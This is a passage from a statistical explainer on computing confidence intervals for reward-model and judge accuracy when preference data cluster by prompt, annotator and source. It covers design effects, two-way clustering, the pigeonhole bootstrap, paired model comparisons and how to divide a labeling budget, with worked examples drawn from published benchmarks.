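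The prior for d matters a lot for preference data. It gives ρ an average of about 0.6 and only about one chance in 8,000 of being below 0.1. This may be reasonable for several questions about one difficult passage, and the prior also easily covers a ρ of 0.3 within prompts. But a ρ of 0.01 within annotators or sources requires a d of 99, and 10,000 draws from this prior would rarely include a d much above 10. Using the model for annotators would therefore assume much stronger clustering than the earlier examples did. A prior with more weight on small values of ρ would avoid this, and comparing results under several priors would show how much the choice matters.

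The sampling procedure has a similar limit on large test sets. With 500 prompts, only a few dozen of the 10,000 draws would be close enough to the data to carry much weight. The interval would then depend partly on which draws happened to land close to the data, so the analyst would need many more draws or a different sampling method.

#### Methods without priors

Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available method without priors that was designed for this kind of data. Anglin tested several such methods, some of them adapted from survey statistics. The study is about programs that classify texts, and having several texts from each person poses the same statistical problem as having several rows from each prompt. Anglin simulated 2,000 people whose texts the program classified correctly 90 percent of the time on average, with a ρ of about 0.1. The samples had 5 to 50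 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each.

With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was as follows:

| Method | Coverage of the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull with effective sample size | 93.0 percent |
| Agresti-Coull with effective sample size and t adjustment | 94.7 percent |
| Bootstrap of whole people, with an added artificial person | 91.7 percent |
| Hierarchical bootstrap, with an added artificial person | 94.7 percent |

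The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies the Wilson interval by adding two successes and two failures before applying the usual formula. Anglin's artificial person has one correct and one incorrect text, which keeps the bootstrap interval from having zero width when every text is correct. Without that addition, the bootstrap that resamples whole people covered the true accuracy less than 90 percent of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. The Wilson interval with both adjustments also had roughly correct coverage.

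These results suggest that a Bayesian model isn't essential for small clustered tests. Anglin's simulation also drew each person's accuracy from a beta distribution, but the adjusted Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals don't rely on that distribution. Their performance with strong clustering is less certain, because Anglin's ρ of 0.1 is far below the average of 0.6 in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

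No method can account for a kind of prompt that the sample doesn't contain, so the only protection is to include more prompts. If a reward model fails completely on 5 percent of prompts and a test set has ten prompts, there is a 60 percent chance that the test set includes none of the prompts the model fails on.

### Software

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that calculates intervals from a table with one row per result. Its function for clustered data resamples whole clusters, so it needs a reasonable number of them. The library's standard table has columns for the item, the model and repeated answers, but none for annotators or sources, so a developer must track those separately.

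Bowyer and colleagues provide a Python library for Bayesian intervals, bayes_evals, and their paper includes about a dozen lines of code for the clustered model. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) combines a hierarchical Bayesian model with clusters based on embeddings, for cases where nobody recorded which prompts are related. The summclust package calculates corrected clustered standard errors (CV3) and measures how much each cluster influences the result.

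## Intervals when prompts, annotators and sources overlap

Methods for a single kind of group assume that outcomes in different groups are independent. The fictional test set of 3,000 rows violates this assumption whether we cluster by prompt or by annotator, because each annotator labeled rows for many prompts and several annotators labeled the rows for each prompt. For simplicity, suppose that a different annotator labeled each of a prompt's six rows, and that each annotator labeled 12 rows from each of the ten sources.

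### Nested and crossed groups

Groups are nested when each smaller group lies entirely within one larger group. In the fictional test set, each pair of responses belongs to one prompt and each prompt comes from one source. In *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) recommend clustering standard errors at the highest level when groups are nested. Rows that share a prompt also share a source, so a standard error clustered by source also allows for correlation within prompts.

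But the highest level may contain very few groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, uses test items built from three sentence templates in one setting and four in another. Its main intervals come from resampling templates and then items within each template. Because there are so few templates, it also reports intervals clustered by item and doesn't rely on either set of intervals alone.

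Prompts and annotators are crossed here, since each annotator labels many prompts and the rows for each prompt come from different annotators. No single way of clustering the rows accounts for both. If rows that share a prompt or an annotator must go in the same cluster, one annotator's 120 rows bring in 120 prompts, the other rows for those prompts bring in more annotators, and soon all 3,000 rows are in one cluster. The estimated standard error is then zero. If rows are instead clustered by each combination of prompt and annotator, every row is its own cluster, because no two rows share both, and the result is the naive standard error.

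How a developer assigns work determines which case applies. If each annotator had labeled all six rows for 20 prompts, prompts would be nested within annotators, and clustering by annotator would account for both.

### Adding up the design effects

Suppose that sharing a prompt adds ρ₁ to the correlation between two rows, sharing an annotator adds ρ₂ and sharing a source adds ρ₃. Rows that share two of these have the sum of the two correlations. Each row shares its prompt with m₁ − 1 other rows, its annotator with m₂ − 1 and its source with m₃ − 1. Adding up a row's correlations with all the rows, including itself, gives

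design effect = 1 + (m₁ − 1)ρ₁ + (m₂ − 1)ρ₂ + (m₃ − 1)ρ₃

The table uses assumed values of 0.3 for prompts, 0.02 for annotators and 0.01 for sources.

| Groupings included | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 | 1,200 | ± 2.3 points |
| Prompt, annotator | 2.5 + 119 × 0.02 = 4.88 | 615 | ± 3.2 points |
| Prompt, annotator, source | 4.88 + 299 × 0.01 = 7.87 | 381 | ± 4.0 points |

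The last interval is not adjusted for having only ten sources. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the multiplier for ten groups, widens it to plus or minus 4.6 points.

More labels from the same prompts, annotators and sources would barely help. As the number of rows grows, the effective sample size approaches

1 / (0.3/500 + 0.02/25 + 0.01/10) = 417

so even millions of extra rows would add only 36 to the current 381.

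If groups have unequal sizes, each m becomes m̃, the average size that gives large groups more weight. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives an equivalent formula for two crossed groupings and calculates these averages for about 100 million Netflix film ratings. On average, a rating comes from a customer with about 646 ratings and is for a film with about 56,200. If sharing a customer and sharing a film each added 0.01 to the correlation between two ratings, the 100 million ratings would be equivalent to about 176,000 independent ones.

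The additive formula gives the same result whether prompts and annotators are nested or crossed, as long as the group sizes and correlations stay the same. It omits interactions, such as an annotator who agrees with the reward model except on prompts about religion. This kind of interaction needs its own term only if some rows share both a prompt and an annotator.

### Two-way clustered standard errors

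An analyst can account for crossed groups without estimating each ρ. Cameron and colleagues' method calculates three clustered variances and combines them:

two-way variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by annotator − variance clustered by both

"Clustered by both" means that each combination of prompt and annotator forms a cluster. The variances clustered by prompt and by annotator both include every row's own variance, so subtracting the variance clustered by both removes the duplicate. With three crossed groupings, the analyst adds the three variances for single groupings, subtracts the three for pairs of groupings and adds the one for all three.

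Two-way clustering by source and annotator is enough for the fictional test set, because each prompt comes from only one source. The table shows the result of each choice of clustering when all three assumed correlations are present. It ignores errors from having few clusters.

| Clustering | Design effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.55 | ± 2.3 points |
| Annotator | 3.49 | ± 2.7 points |
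| Source | 5.71 | ± 3.4 points |
| Prompt and annotator | 5.04 | ± 3.2 points |
| Source and annotator | 7.87 | ± 4.0 points |

In the last line, 5.71 and 3.49 add up to 9.20. Clustering by each combination of source and annotator gives 1.33, and subtracting this leaves 7.87.

#### Negative variances

In small samples, the subtraction can make the two-way standard error smaller than the error from clustering one way. In the earlier example with five prompts and four rows each, suppose the same four annotators each labeled one row per prompt. The reward model disagrees with one annotator on prompts C and D, with two others only on D, and never with the fourth. The squared totals of the deviations add up to 6.8 for prompts, 2 for annotators and 3.2 for single rows. The two-way standard error is therefore √(6.8 + 2 − 3.2)/20, or 11.8 points, compared with 13.0 points from clustering by prompt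 alone.

If the four errors had instead fallen on four different prompts and four different annotators, the sum would be 0.8 + 0 − 3.2, or −2.4, but a variance can't be negative. In Cameron and colleagues' experience, negative estimates are uncommon and occur mainly when there are very few clusters and no real need for a second grouping. They suggest using the largest of the single-grouping standard errors instead.

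MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, propose always using the largest of the two-way standard error and the two single-grouping ones. This also protects against two-way variances that are positive but far too small. The rule gives 13.0 points for the first pattern of errors but only 4.5 for the second. That is about half the naive standard error of 8.9, so it's worth including the naive one in the comparison too.

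Leaving out the subtraction also prevents negative variances, but it can make the interval much too wide. If all rows are independent, the estimated variance is about twice the correct value. With the assumed correlations for prompts and annotators, the design effect would be 5.88 instead of 4.88, and the interval would be about 10 percent too wide.

#### Few annotators or sources

Two-way clustering needs many clusters in both groupings. Having 500 prompts doesn't make up for only 25 annotators, so analysts conventionally take the interval's multiplier from a t distribution based on the smaller number of clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues found that two-way intervals are still often unreliable in small samples. In their simulations of regression models, leaving out one cluster at a time and using the largest standard error often worked much better.

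Adding an unnecessary second grouping does little harm when each grouping has many clusters, because the two-way variance approaches the correct single-grouping variance, as *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) shows. But the choice of groupings still depends on the target population. According to *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), two-way clustering is justified only if researchers sampled or assigned clusters along both dimensions.

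### Resampling prompts and annotators

The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples prompts and annotators separately. For the fictional test set, the analyst draws 500 prompts with replacement, then 25 annotators with replacement, and keeps the rows whose prompt and annotator were both drawn. If a row's prompt was drawn twice and its annotator three times, the row counts six times. The analyst calculates the accuracy and repeats the procedure several thousand times.

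Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method in a very broad class gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of an average over crossed groups. This holds even in the simplest case, where every annotator labels every prompt and all effects of the same kind have equal variance.

Owen shows that the pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance by about twice the naive variance, which adds 2 to the design effect. For prompts and annotators in the fictional test set, the design effect would be about 6.88 instead of 4.88, and the interval would be plus or minus 3.8 points instead of 3.2. The excess matters less when groups are large and the rows within them are strongly correlated. If the rows are independent, the estimated variance is three times the true variance, and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide as it should be.

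An analyst could subtract twice the naive variance from the bootstrap variance, but Owen notes that the result might be negative. It is often simpler to accept a slightly wide interval. In many settings the excess width disappears when there are enough groups of each kind, and *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the bootstrap is valid in the limit.

*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the method to any number of crossed groupings by using random weights. In one version, the analyst flips a coin to give each prompt and each annotator a weight of 0 or 2, then weights each row by the product of its prompt and annotator weights. A third crossed grouping would add a third weight to the product. The method overestimates the variance more as groupings are added. For independent rows, the estimate is about three times too large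 with two groupings and seven times too large with three. When prompts are nested within sources, the analyst can avoid a third weight by resampling whole sources and annotators.

### A crossed random-effects model

A third approach is to estimate the prompt, annotator and source effects directly with a logistic model:

log-odds of agreement = β + prompt effect + annotator effect + source effect

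Each kind of effect comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance. Fitting the model shows how much each grouping contributes to the variance, which two-way clustering and the pigeonhole bootstrap do not. The developer can then predict how the interval would change with more annotators or sources.

β doesn't translate directly into overall accuracy. It gives the accuracy for a prompt, annotator and source with average effects, which is usually higher than the average accuracy when the reward model does better than guessing. This is easiest to calculate for a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. If average accuracy is 80 percent and the correlation within prompts is about 0.3, accuracy on a typical prompt is about 88 percent. A developer who converted β into a percentage and reported it as accuracy would overstate the result by eight points.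 The correct figure requires averaging the model's predictions over the distributions of the effects.

The model can also give intervals that are too narrow if its assumptions are wrong or a grouping has few members. Ten sources provide little information about the variance between sources, and the software may estimate it as zero. Annotators may differ in ways that a normal distribution doesn't capture, for instance if most agree closely with the reward model and a few almost never do.

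Such models are slow to fit on large datasets, though faster methods exist. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) applies one of them to data in which customers and items are crossed. Ignoring the crossed groups made the estimated variances 3 to 954 times too small, depending on the quantity estimated. Standard errors designed to remain valid when the model is wrong agreed closely with those from the pigeonhole bootstrap, which is a useful check on any fitted model.

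Leaving out one of the crossed groupings can change a study's conclusions. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, made by 262 people. An earlier analysis had accounted for differences between comments but not between individual annotators, and had found effects of annotators' demographic characteristics. The reanalysis accounted for both and found no clear overall effect of any annotator characteristic. Maurer and colleagues suggest that adding annotator effects may explain the difference. Because each person rated about 50 comments, the ratings provide much less evidence about demographic groups than the same number of independent ratings would. The reanalysis also used a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero, which may explain part of the difference.

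### Words, readers and cases

Herbert Clark raised the same problem in psychology in 1973, when he criticized language studies that treated their participants as a sample but their words as fixed. People in an experiment might recognize one kind of word faster than another only because of the particular words the researcher chose. Repeating the experiment with more people would confirm the difference for those words but wouldn't show that it holds for others.

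Clark called for tests that treat both people and words as samples, and offered a shortcut that combines separate tests for each. If F₁ is the test statistic calculated across people and F₂ the one calculated across words, the combined statistic is at least F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂). If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, this minimum is only 3. A result can therefore look convincing for new people and for new words separately, but not for both at once.

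Radiology studies often have a few doctors, called readers, all read the same set of scans, so readers are crossed with patients' cases. A hospital wants to know how well an imaging method will work with other doctors and other patients, so the error bar has to include both sources of variation. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published a widely used method for this in 1992. Preference data usually have many more missing annotator-prompt pairs than radiology studies have missing readings, because most annotators see only a small fraction of the prompts.

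### Recent uses with language models

Most recent studies of crossed groups in language-model evaluation concern ratings rather than reward-model accuracy. *CyclicJudge* (2026) used several language models to judge other models' answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, differences between questions were the largest source of variation in a single score. But averaging over questions doesn't remove differences in how generously the judges scored, so these accounted for over 94 percent of the variance in the overall benchmark score with the study's default settings.

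In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured these sources of variation in three judges' safety ratings of 141 responses. Of the variance in the average rating, 73 percent came from overall differences between judges, their disagreements about particular responses, and their different reactions to the wording of the instructions. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than corrected ones, which implies design effects of roughly 4.5 to 11.

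In Messing's simulations, naive intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they narrowed while the uncertainty from judges and instructions stayed the same. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error for the safety ratings by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much, with five versions and eight repetitions, would cut it by only another 5 percent. Messing's intervals include uncertainty about other judges, so they are too wide for a claim about only the chosen panel.

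Human panels can be just as limiting. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models summarize 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and the same three people rated every summary. Tests that treated these three people as the only ones of interest found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but tests that treated them as a sample of possible annotators found none. The annotators disagreed about the models more than the models' average ratings differed, and removing one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases. The models may still differ in quality, because a test based on three people can easily miss real differences.

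Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators for the 290 sentences, and that with only three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough. The estimate of 27 is probably too low. In their analysis of variance, the figure is 11.85 for differences between models and 20.25 for annotators' disagreements about models. The standard calculation subtracts the second from the first, which leaves no measurable difference between the models. These ratings therefore can't establish how many annotators would be enough.

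Training runs can also be crossed with prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models five times with each method and tested every run on the same 1,123 prompts. They resampled both runs and prompts to compare the responses that the reward models selected. With only five runs, a simple bootstrap is still likely to underestimate the variation between runs.

Some studies use nested resampling even though their groups are crossed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples 53 groups, called runners, and then cases within each runner, although the runners share cases. It acknowledges that this corrects for the largest source of dependence but isn't a full crossed resample. The interval could be too narrow for a claim about new cases, because each runner gets a separate draw of cases.

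### Missing annotator IDs

None of these methods can separate the annotators' contribution if the dataset doesn't record who labeled each row, but the developer can calculate the interval for a range of plausible values. The table below shows these intervals for the fictional test set, with 80 percent accuracy, a ρ of 0.3 within prompts and the work divided equally among annotators. It leaves out sources.

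| Number of annotators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 2.3 | ± 3.4 | ± 4.2 | ± 6.0 | ± 8.1 |
| 25 | ± 2.3 | ± 2.7 | ± 3.2 | ± 4.2 | ± 5.4 |
| 100 | ± 2.3 | ± 2.4 | ± 2.5 | ± 2.8 | ± 3.3 |
| 500 | ± 2.3 | ± 2.3 | ± 2.3 | ± 2.4 | ± 2.5 |

If annotators did unequal amounts of work, the developer should use the effective number of annotators rather than the number hired. A dataset's documentation often gives only the number hired, so it is best to try a lower number as well. With 10 or 25 annotators, the interval should also use a larger multiplier.

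Published figures for annotator effects are often a poor guide to ρ because they can include differences in how harshly people rate, which may not affect which response in a pair they prefer. In ratings collected to validate *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, these differences accounted for 27 to 33 percent of the variance.

The developer can also work backward from a decision. Suppose a reward model must be at least 76 percent accurate, and it measures 80 percent. The interval stays above 76 percent as long as the design effect is below about 7.8. For the interval to extend below 76 percent, ρ would have to exceed about 0.045 with 25 annotators, or about 0.18 with 100. If nobody knows whether there were 25 annotators or 100, a ρ of 0.1 would leave the decision unresolved.

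Other records may narrow the range. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that timestamps are often available even when annotator IDs aren't reliable. Rows labeled one after another may come from the same person, but only if few people were working at once. The organization that holds the IDs could provide much better information without identifying anyone by replacing each ID with a random code or publishing the number of rows each person labeled. Outside analysts could use the codes to calculate two-way standard errors for any reward model, but they could use the row counts only to choose which line of the table applies.

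## What changes for reward-model scores and comparisons

Some recent papers on reward models give accuracies with no error bars, others treat every row as independent, and a few resample whole prompts. Whether a naive interval is wrong, and whether a clustered one is wider, depends on how the developers made the rows and what they conclude from the scores.

### Scores without error bars

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models reusable written instructions for judging responses. On RewardBench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 68.27 percent without the instructions, 84.91 percent with a simple version and 86.78 percent with the full method. The main results table has no error bars.

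RewardBench 2 has one right-or-wrong outcome per prompt, so the number of prompts and their weights matter more here than clustering. The average gives five sections equal weight, and Yue and colleagues used 100 prompts from each section to develop the instructions. The published percentages imply that this left 395 test prompts in the largest section but only 60 in the section on following precise instructions. Those 60 prompts contribute more than half of the variance of the 86.78 percent average, which has an interval of roughly plus or minus 2.8 points even if all prompts are independent. (The true figure is probably a little smaller, because each score averages three runs.)

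The full method's 18.5-point gain over DeepSeek-V4-Flash without instructions and its 11.4-point lead over the next-best underlying model, which also had the full instructions, are both far too large to be due to chance. But its lead over the simple version is only 1.9 points, with an interval of plus or minus 4.1 points if the two scores vary independently. Both versions judged the same prompts, which would narrow the interval, but their outcomes would need a correlation of about 0.8 for this lead to be statistically significant.

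Clustering matters more in the same study's tests on RM-Bench, which has nine rows per prompt. The chat section has 129 prompts, and Yue and colleagues used 50 of them to develop the instructions, leaving 79 prompts (711 rows). At 70 percent accuracy, the naive interval is ±3.4 points, but it widens to ±6.2 points with an assumed ρ of 0.3 within prompts.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has even more rows per question. Each question in its PointRubric dataset has four responses, and a judge decides whether each response meets each of six criteria, so the 521 test questions yield 12,504 labels. The two best judges, based on models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, agree with 91.4 and 91.3 percent of the labels after weighting the criteria by importance.

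These labels are very likely dependent, because 24 of them share a question and six share a response. If we ignore the weights, the naive interval is about ±0.5 points, and an assumed ρ of 0.1 would widen it to ±0.9. With either interval, a difference of 0.1 points is too small to show which judge is better on new questions.

All the labels also come from GPT-4o. When Xie and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9 percent of the criteria, again after weighting. The best small judges therefore agree with GPT-4o about as often as Xie and colleagues did, and further gains might only mean that a judge has learned GPT-4o's labeling tendencies.

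### Intervals that treat rows as independent

Clustering by prompt or user is unlikely to distort the Wilson intervals for the three sections of *Personalized RewardBench*, because each row comes from a different user's question.

Annotators probably don't create large clusters either. Gemini-3-Flash was instructed to write one response that followed the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them, and these instructions determined which response counted as better. Five people then divided the pairs among themselves and checked their quality. They affected the benchmark mainly by sending responses back for rewriting, which happened in 156 of the 2,830 pairs in the first round.

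The Wilson intervals are therefore reasonable for accuracy on new users' questions when Gemini-3-Flash generates the pairs in the same way. They don't cover accuracy on pairs from other language models, because all the benchmark's pairs come from Gemini-3-Flash.

The paper also claims that the intervals show its rankings to be "statistically robust". But in the arts section, the two best of the six models with intervals score 66.7 and 66.1 percent, and their intervals overlap almost completely. In the lifestyle section, the top three are within 1.2 points of one another. The published intervals can't separate these models, but a test of their differences still could, because the models judged the same rows.

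The paper also claims that the benchmark predicts which reward models will be most useful in practice. Here too, the number of rows is the wrong sample size, because the evidence is a rank correlation across six reward models. That correlation is 0.26 when the models choose among 16 responses and 0.37 when they are used to train a chatbot. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Adding rows would measure each model's accuracy more precisely but would not increase the number of models.

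### Intervals that resample prompts

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether annotators' strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reproducible than their weak ones. They set aside each annotator's vote on a pair and analyzed it only if all the other annotators agreed on which response was better. This gave 7,165 votes on 2,467 pairs.

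Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator and checked how often that annotator agreed with the others. Agreement was 96.35 percent when the others had a weak preference on average and 100 percent when they had a strong one. The researchers resampled whole prompts and found an interval of 2.98 to 4.32 points for this 3.65-point difference.

The naive interval is plus or minus 0.65 points, almost as wide as the 0.67 from resampling prompts, even though there are almost three votes per pair. The two are close because of the selection rule, under which a vote qualifies only if the other annotators agree with each other. If one annotator disagrees with everyone else about a pair, only that annotator's vote qualifies, so no pair contributes more than one disagreement. Resampling prompts was still the right choice, since the analysts couldn't assume in advance that it would make so little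 difference.

A test set drawn from HelpSteer3's training file could need a larger correction. Without ties, the file has 36,299 rows for 22,756 prompts. Khorasani and colleagues found that 22,112 of these prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, so many of the extra rows seem to repeat a pair already in the file. If all rows with the same prompt were copies, the correct interval would be at least 26 percent wider than the naive one.

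### Comparing two reward models

Developers usually want to know which of two reward models is better. Suppose one model scores 82 percent on the fictional 3,000-row test set and another scores 80 percent. Exactly one model is right on 420 rows, or 14 percent of the set. The first model is right on 240 of these rows and the second on 180.

Let Dᵢ be 1 if only the first model is right on row i, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of the Dᵢ is the gap of 0.02, and their variance is 0.14 − 0.02², or 0.1396. If the rows are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1396/3,000), or 0.68 percentage points. The gap divided by its standard error, z, is 2.9, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

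An analyst with only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent, which would give a standard error of 1.01 points and a z of 2.0. Miller recommends the paired calculation because it reduces the variance whenever two models tend to score low on the same questions. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

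To allow for clusters, Miller applies the clustered standard error to the differences:

paired clustered standard error = √[Σⱼ(Σᵢ(Dᵢⱼ − D̄))²] / n

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference on row i of cluster j, and D̄ is the mean difference. To cluster by both prompt and annotator, the analyst can calculate a two-way standard error from the same differences.

The fictional test set has six rows per prompt and 120 per annotator. The table uses the additive design effect with assumed correlations between the differences, not between either model's outcomes.

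| Assumed correlations | Design effect | 95 percent interval for the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.7 to 3.3 points | 2.9 |
| Prompt 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 3.9 points | 2.1 |
| Prompt 0.2, annotator 0.01 | 3.19 | −0.4 to 4.4 points | 1.6 |

The first model's lead is clearly significant if we treat the rows as independent, barely significant after allowing for shared prompts, and not significant after also allowing for shared annotators. A gap stays significant at the 5% level if the design effect is below (z/1.96)², where z is the z-score calculated as if the rows were independent. For this gap, the limit is about 2.2.

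### When pairing removes shared difficulty

When two reward models score the same comparisons, a prompt affects the gap in their accuracy only if it is harder for one model than for the other. Pairing their results can therefore remove much, and sometimes all, of the correlation within prompts.

Write vA and vB for the variances of the two models' outcomes, ρA and ρB for their intraclass correlations, and vD for the variance of the differences. Let c be the covariance between the first model's outcome on one row and the second model's outcome on another row of the same prompt. The correlation between the differences is then

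ρD = (ρAvA + ρBvB − 2c) / vD

The next table assumes that both models have a ρ of 0.3 within prompts and varies how similar their accuracies are from prompt to prompt. It leaves out annotators.

| Correlation between the two models' accuracies across prompts | ρD | Design effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

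A single model with a ρ of 0.3 has a design effect of 2.5. The correction for the gap is smaller than that in the first two lines and larger in the last two. It can be larger because pairing also removes variation that the models share on individual rows, so differences between prompts make up more of the remaining variation.

Two reward models trained on similar data probably make errors on many of the same prompts, so pairing their results by prompt should narrow the error bar on the gap between their accuracies. Differences between annotators can widen it if the models reward different qualities. Suppose one model scores long answers higher, the other scores short ones higher, and annotators differ in which they prefer. An annotator who prefers long answers will raise the first model's accuracy and lower the second's, which changes the gap by more than it changes either score.

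To calculate ρD, a developer needs both models' outcomes on every row, along with the prompt and annotator IDs. The two models' separate error bars don't provide enough information.

### Rankings of many models

A leaderboard will show differences even among equally good models. Suppose ten reward models have the same true accuracy and, for any two of them, exactly one is right on 14 percent of the fictional test set's rows. If the rows are independent, the average gap between the best and worst scores will be about 1.5 points. With the design effect of 3.19 from the comparison above, it will be about 2.7 points.

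To see which ranks are uncertain, the developer can resample whole prompts, rank all the models on each resample and report each model's range of ranks. All the models must be ranked on the same resample, because drawing separate prompts for each would lose the benefit of pairing. If the choice of annotators also affects the scores, the developer should resample annotators too.

### A published benchmark with five pairs per prompt

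Few benchmarks publish the row-level results needed for these calculations, but trying a range of correlations can still show which gaps are large enough to trust. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that suits this exercise. One part uses problems with checkable answers from five existing tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered a sample of problems 32 times. For each of the 2,555 resulting sets of answers, the benchmark has five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, or 12,775 pairs in total.

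A problem can have more than five pairs because several of the four language models may have answered it. The table therefore gives intervals for five pairs per problem and for the extreme case in which all four models answered every problem. The correlations are assumptions. The calculation also treats the two reward models' scores as independent, so the true intervals are probably narrower.

| Assumed ρ | Interval for a gap, 5 pairs per problem | Interval for a gap, 20 pairs per problem |
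|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 1.1 points | ± 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | ± 1.4 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 0.3 | ± 1.7 points | ± 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | ± 2.0 points | ± 3.7 points |

The best reward model in the published results, Athene-RM-70B, averages 69.0 percent across the five tests. A version of Claude 3.5 prompted as a judge averages 68.4 percent, and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B averages 64.2 percent. Athene's 4.8-point lead over OffsetBias is larger than every interval in the table. Its 0.6-point lead over Claude is within all of them, although a paired test might distinguish the two.

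Gaps on a single test are less certain. On coding, OffsetBias leads Athene 74 percent to 68 percent. If the pairs are independent, the interval for this gap is plus or minus 2.5 points. With five pairs per problem and a ρ of 0.3, it is 3.7 points, and with 20 pairs per problem and the same ρ, it would be 6.4, slightly more than the gap. These are all 2024 models, so the results don't show which current reward model is best, but a newer model with a similar accuracy would need about the same lead for the gap to exceed its interval.

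The benchmark's other part has 16,038 human choices from 6,120 people, an average of 2.6 per person. With an assumed ρ of 0.01, the design effect for annotators would be less than 1.02 if everyone had made the same number of choices. The design effect would rise to 1.49 if a few people had made enough choices to bring m̃, the average cluster size weighted toward large clusters, to 50. Reporting the largest number of choices by any one person would let readers judge whether that is plausible.

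### How many pairs to collect per prompt

A developer who plans a new test set has to divide the budget between more prompts and more pairs per prompt. Let a be the cost of obtaining a prompt, b the cost of producing and labeling one pair, and m the number of pairs per prompt. A budget of C then pays for J = C/(a + bm) prompts. The variance of the accuracy is

p(1 − p)/J × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Substituting for J shows that this is proportional to

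(a + bm)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = aρ + b(1 − ρ) + bρm + a(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best number of pairs per prompt = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a prompt costs ten times as much as a pair and ρ is 0.3, the best number of pairs per prompt is √(10 × 0.7/0.3), or about 4.8. At those prices, the fictional test set of 500 prompts with six pairs each costs as much as 8,000 pairs. The table shows other test sets that the same budget could buy.

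| Pairs per prompt | Prompts | Rows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 727 | 727 | 727 |
| 3 | 615 | 1,846 | 1,154 |
| 5 | 533 | 2,667 | 1,212 |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 364 | 4,364 | 1,015 |
| 24 | 235 | 5,647 | 715 |

The developer doesn't need to know ρ exactly, since anything from three to six pairs per prompt gives nearly the same precision. With 24 pairs per prompt, though, the developer would get almost twice as many rows as in the fictional test set but a much smaller effective sample size.

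If the developer can take prompts from a chatbot's logs at half the cost of a pair, the best number of pairs per prompt falls to about one. If the test set is mainly for comparing models, the developer should use ρD in the formula. With a ρD of 0.2 and prompts that cost ten times as much as a pair, the best number is about six.

The same reasoning applies to annotators. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 within prompts and 0.01 within annotators, which leaves 0.69 of the variance to individual rows. The best number of rows per annotator is √(k × 0.69/0.01), where k is the cost of recruiting and training an annotator divided by the cost of a pair. If k is 50, each annotator should label about 59 rows. This is about half as many as in the fictional test set, so the developer should hire more annotators and give each one fewer rows.

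### How many judgments a comparison needs

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a simple budget rule for studies in which people choose between two chatbots. Suppose people prefer one chatbot with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is called the preference margin. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting this preference at the 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

n = 2.63/δ²

independent judgments, not counting ties. The number 2.63 is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 1.28 from the 90 percent chance. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments.

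In the paper's example, one chatbot wins 56 percent of 50 judgments in a pilot study. With that margin of 0.06 over an even split, the full study needs about 731 judgments. This estimate is rough, because the pilot's 95 percent interval runs from 42 to 70 percent. The full study could need fewer than 70 judgments, or, if the chatbots are equally good, no number could be enough.

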